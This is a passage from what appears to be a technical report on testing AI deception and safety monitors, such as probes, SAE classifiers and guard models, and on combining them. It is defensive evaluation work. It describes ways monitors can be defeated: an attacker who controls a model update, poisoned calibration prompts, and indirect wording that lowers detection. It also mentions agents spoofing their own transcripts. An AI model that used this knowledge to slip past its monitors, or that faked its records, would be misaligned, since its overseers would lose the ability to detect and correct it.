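After each update to the model, the team reruns the monitor on the same harmless answers and labelled lies, using the old threshold. A change in the false positive rate, or in recall for any kind of lie, means the monitor needs repair. The team should test each monitor separately, because an update can affect some more than others. In Duan's experiments, updates lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal data, but in only 8% for probes that detected requests the model should refuse.

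If a monitor guides training, testing it only at release is too late. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A label-free map between old and new activations, like Duan's, restored the probes in all nine cases tested.

Harmless answers alone aren't enough for these checks. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the monitor to miss one category of harmful prompt. The attack worked for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five runs. Neither a check on AUROC nor an estimate of the false positive rate detected it. Labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed each successful attack, which is a good reason to keep measuring recall separately for each category.

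The stored harmless prompts need protection too. Suppose the team resets its threshold to flag ten of 1,000 stored prompts. If somebody has replaced ten of them with very high-scoring harmful prompts, only those ten will score above the new threshold. When Shire and Kim poisoned 1% of the stored prompts in this way, the new threshold flagged only 0.6–1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Cases that other safeguards would not stop

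A monitor adds nothing by flagging a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately on requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The test used 647 harmful requests, each in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

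Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, gave these results on the indirect versions:

| Monitor | What it reads | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
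| Attention probe | Activations | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

All seven monitors did worse on the harmful requests that the model answers. The linear probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only about one in five of these requests. Karne traces the gap to how explicitly the requests are worded. As a request becomes less explicit, the model's internal measure of harm falls, so the model is more likely to answer, and a probe that relies on the same measure is less likely to flag the request.

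A team samples several of the model's responses to each harmful request, has a judge model label which ones comply, and reports the monitor's recall on the requests that the model complies with at least once. If this is much lower than recall on refused requests, the usual benchmark score overstates the monitor's performance.

Training can then close much of the gap. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three versions to the training data lowered that false-positive rate to 1.1%, but also lowered recall to 89%. The guard no longer treated indirectness as a sign of harm, although it flagged more harmless requests that contained violent-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

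Karne didn't test an SAE-based monitor and studied users' requests, not lies by the model. But an SAE reads the same activations as the probes, so it could easily have the same weakness. For a deception monitor, the equivalent measure would be recall on lies that the company's reviewers and automated checks don't already catch.

### Synthetic data with known concepts

All the tests so far rely on people or other models to decide which concept is present. Synthetic data avoid this problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in a space of 768 dimensions. Some concepts tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept occurs only when a general one does. These conditions produce absorption and hedging.

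The researchers trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They treated each latent as a detector for the concept whose direction it matched best. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.88 means missing 12 of every 100 cases, while 0.974 means missing fewer than three.

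Because every concept in this benchmark is a direction by design, the latents' failures can't be due to concepts that are too complicated for an SAE to represent. As in real models, a higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision, and the SAEs that explained the most variance were not the best detectors.

The average score may understate blind spots because it leaves out concepts that no latent matches, and an SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 concepts. The standard settings are also meant to make each concept occur in at least one of every 2,000 activations, but deception may be far rarer. A team could change the benchmark's settings to add a rare "deception" concept, with several specific kinds of lie beneath it, and check which latents fire. A failure would be a reason to doubt the SAE's design, but a success would show only that the design can work when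 concepts behave as the simulation assumes.

A known-answer test should check whether a latent fires on a concept, as well as whether its decoder direction matches. In Bal's toy model, a poorly trained SAE had latents that closely matched 17 of 22 concepts in decoder direction but never fired on them. A well-trained SAE had the same problem with two of 22 concepts. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had a closely matching latent, and one of those seven latents failed to fire.

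### Models trained to have a known behaviour

Researchers can also build a model organism, a real language model trained to have a hidden behaviour, and check whether a tool finds that behaviour. In one earlier exercise, teams found a model's hidden objective partly by inspecting which SAE latents were active. But success may depend on how the model acquired the behaviour.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks. The models treated false claims about baking cakes as true, favored Italian food, or mentioned submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

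The models still differed widely in how easily interpretability tools could identify the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods varied by quirk. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal post-training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises, often made it harder to find. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk, often did too. An investigator model using a tool that translates activations into descriptions identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the distilled ones.

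SAEs revealed very little in this study. The researchers used prompts unrelated to the quirk, identified the latents that fired more than they had before training, and measured what share of them had a relevant label. That share exceeded the level expected from noise in only one of the 12 models tested, and only narrowly (6.2% against 5.7%). When the prompts were about military subjects, the share exceeded the noise level in all five submarine models. The SAE was therefore more useful once somebody knew which topic to ask about.

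These results come from models with about a billion parameters and a single SAE with 16,384 latents. The task was to find an unknown quirk from latent labels, not to recognise lies with a trained classifier. To test a deception monitor, a team could use different training methods, including distillation, to produce several models that tell the same lie equally often. If the monitor's recall is high for one model and low for another, the high recall is partly due to how the team trained that model. Even high recall on all of them wouldn't prove that the monitor detects deception that arises on its own.

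### The shortage of labelled deception

Most of these tests need examples that somebody has correctly labelled as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are lacking for the most dangerous kind, in which a model deliberately causes a false belief to achieve some outcome. They identify three difficulties:

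- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. Many test prompts describe a fictional situation that encourages lying, and the model may treat this as an instruction to play a deceptive character.
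- The prompt may change what the model believes. An answer that contradicts an earlier one would then be honest.

A raw-activation probe trained on role-play may find only lies that resemble role-play, which seriously limits its use for finding a monitor's misses. If the SAE-based classifier was trained on the same examples, both may miss the same strategic lies, and comparing them would not reveal those misses.

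The team can avoid part of the problem by testing for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. For example, it can check a log to see whether software tests passed, and so identify a false report without guessing at the model's motives. It must still check that the model had seen the result, because otherwise the report may be a mistake. Labels based on the chain of thought are clear when a model writes down its plan to deceive, but they would classify a deceptive response as honest whenever the plan was unwritten. A detector could then score well by recognising only deception that the model has put into words.

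Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also consider examples from ordinary use, which may be more realistic but have many possible explanations. Later incidents, such as agents spoofing parts of their own transcripts in 2026, provide more examples. Deciding whether such behaviour is strategic would still require experiments that change what the model knows or what it stands to gain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda claim only that nobody can currently test properly whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

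Some detectors don't need labelled lies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that learn what a model's activations, or its SAE latents, look like on trusted prompts and flag departures from that pattern. But they may flag an honest answer because it is unusual, or miss lies that a model tells routinely on familiar tasks because those lies fit the pattern.

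The team also can't use the overlap between the detectors to estimate how many lies both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 lies flagged by the probe and 50 flagged by the monitor, with 45 flagged by both, for a total of 85 different lies. If the two detectors missed lies independently, the estimated total would be 80 × 50/45, or about 89, which leaves about four undiscovered. But the estimate would still be 89 if there were another 60 lies of a kind that neither detector recognises.

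Reading a random sample of answers that neither detector flagged avoids this assumption, but it takes a lot of work when lies are rare. If reviewers find no lies in 3,000 answers, there could still be as many as 100 lies per 100,000 answers. Lowering that bound to 10 per 100,000 requires reading about 30,000 answers without finding a lie. The team could concentrate on situations where the model has a reason to lie, but the bound would then apply only to those situations. The reviewers also have to recognise a lie when they read it.

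### Combining monitors whose failures differ

Two monitors help most when they miss different lies. If they have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of lies that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of lies, the share of lies that both miss is 4% if their misses are independent, 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same lies.

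Safety monitors can miss many of the same requests even when they work differently. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Of 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softened, the best single monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false positive rate, the best single monitor would have missed 116, so most of the improvement came from tolerating more false alarms.

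The comparison therefore has to use the same false positive rate for a combination of monitors as for a single monitor. When Karne held the combinations to 1%, flagging a request whenever either of two monitors did was never better than using the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for one pair. Combining all seven monitors let through 184 requests, more than the best monitor did alone.

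The same limit applies to using a separate probe for each kind of deception, which Natarajan and colleagues suggest may work better than one general probe. Ten probes that each flag a different 1% of honest answers would together flag 10% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each probe would need a threshold that flags about 0.1%, which would lower its recall.

A team should choose a second monitor by how many of the first one's misses it catches, not by its overall recall. Suppose an SAE-based classifier catches 80 of 100 lies. A raw-activation probe trained on the same examples catches 75, including only five of the classifier's 20 misses. A program that compares the assistant's claims with its logs catches 40, but these include 12 of the classifier's misses. Adding the program would therefore raise the total to 92, compared with 85 for the probe. The team should repeat this count for each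 kind of lie, setting the thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%.

The log checker adds more than a probe because it doesn't use the model's activations or learn from labelled lies. But it can't check an invented opinion or a concealed motive, so a probe may be the better second monitor for those. If the team trains the probe on different kinds of lie, or places it at a different layer, its misses may overlap less with the classifier's. If the company uses one monitor's verdicts to train the assistant, it should keep another out of training, so that the second monitor may still catch lies the assistant learns to get past the first.
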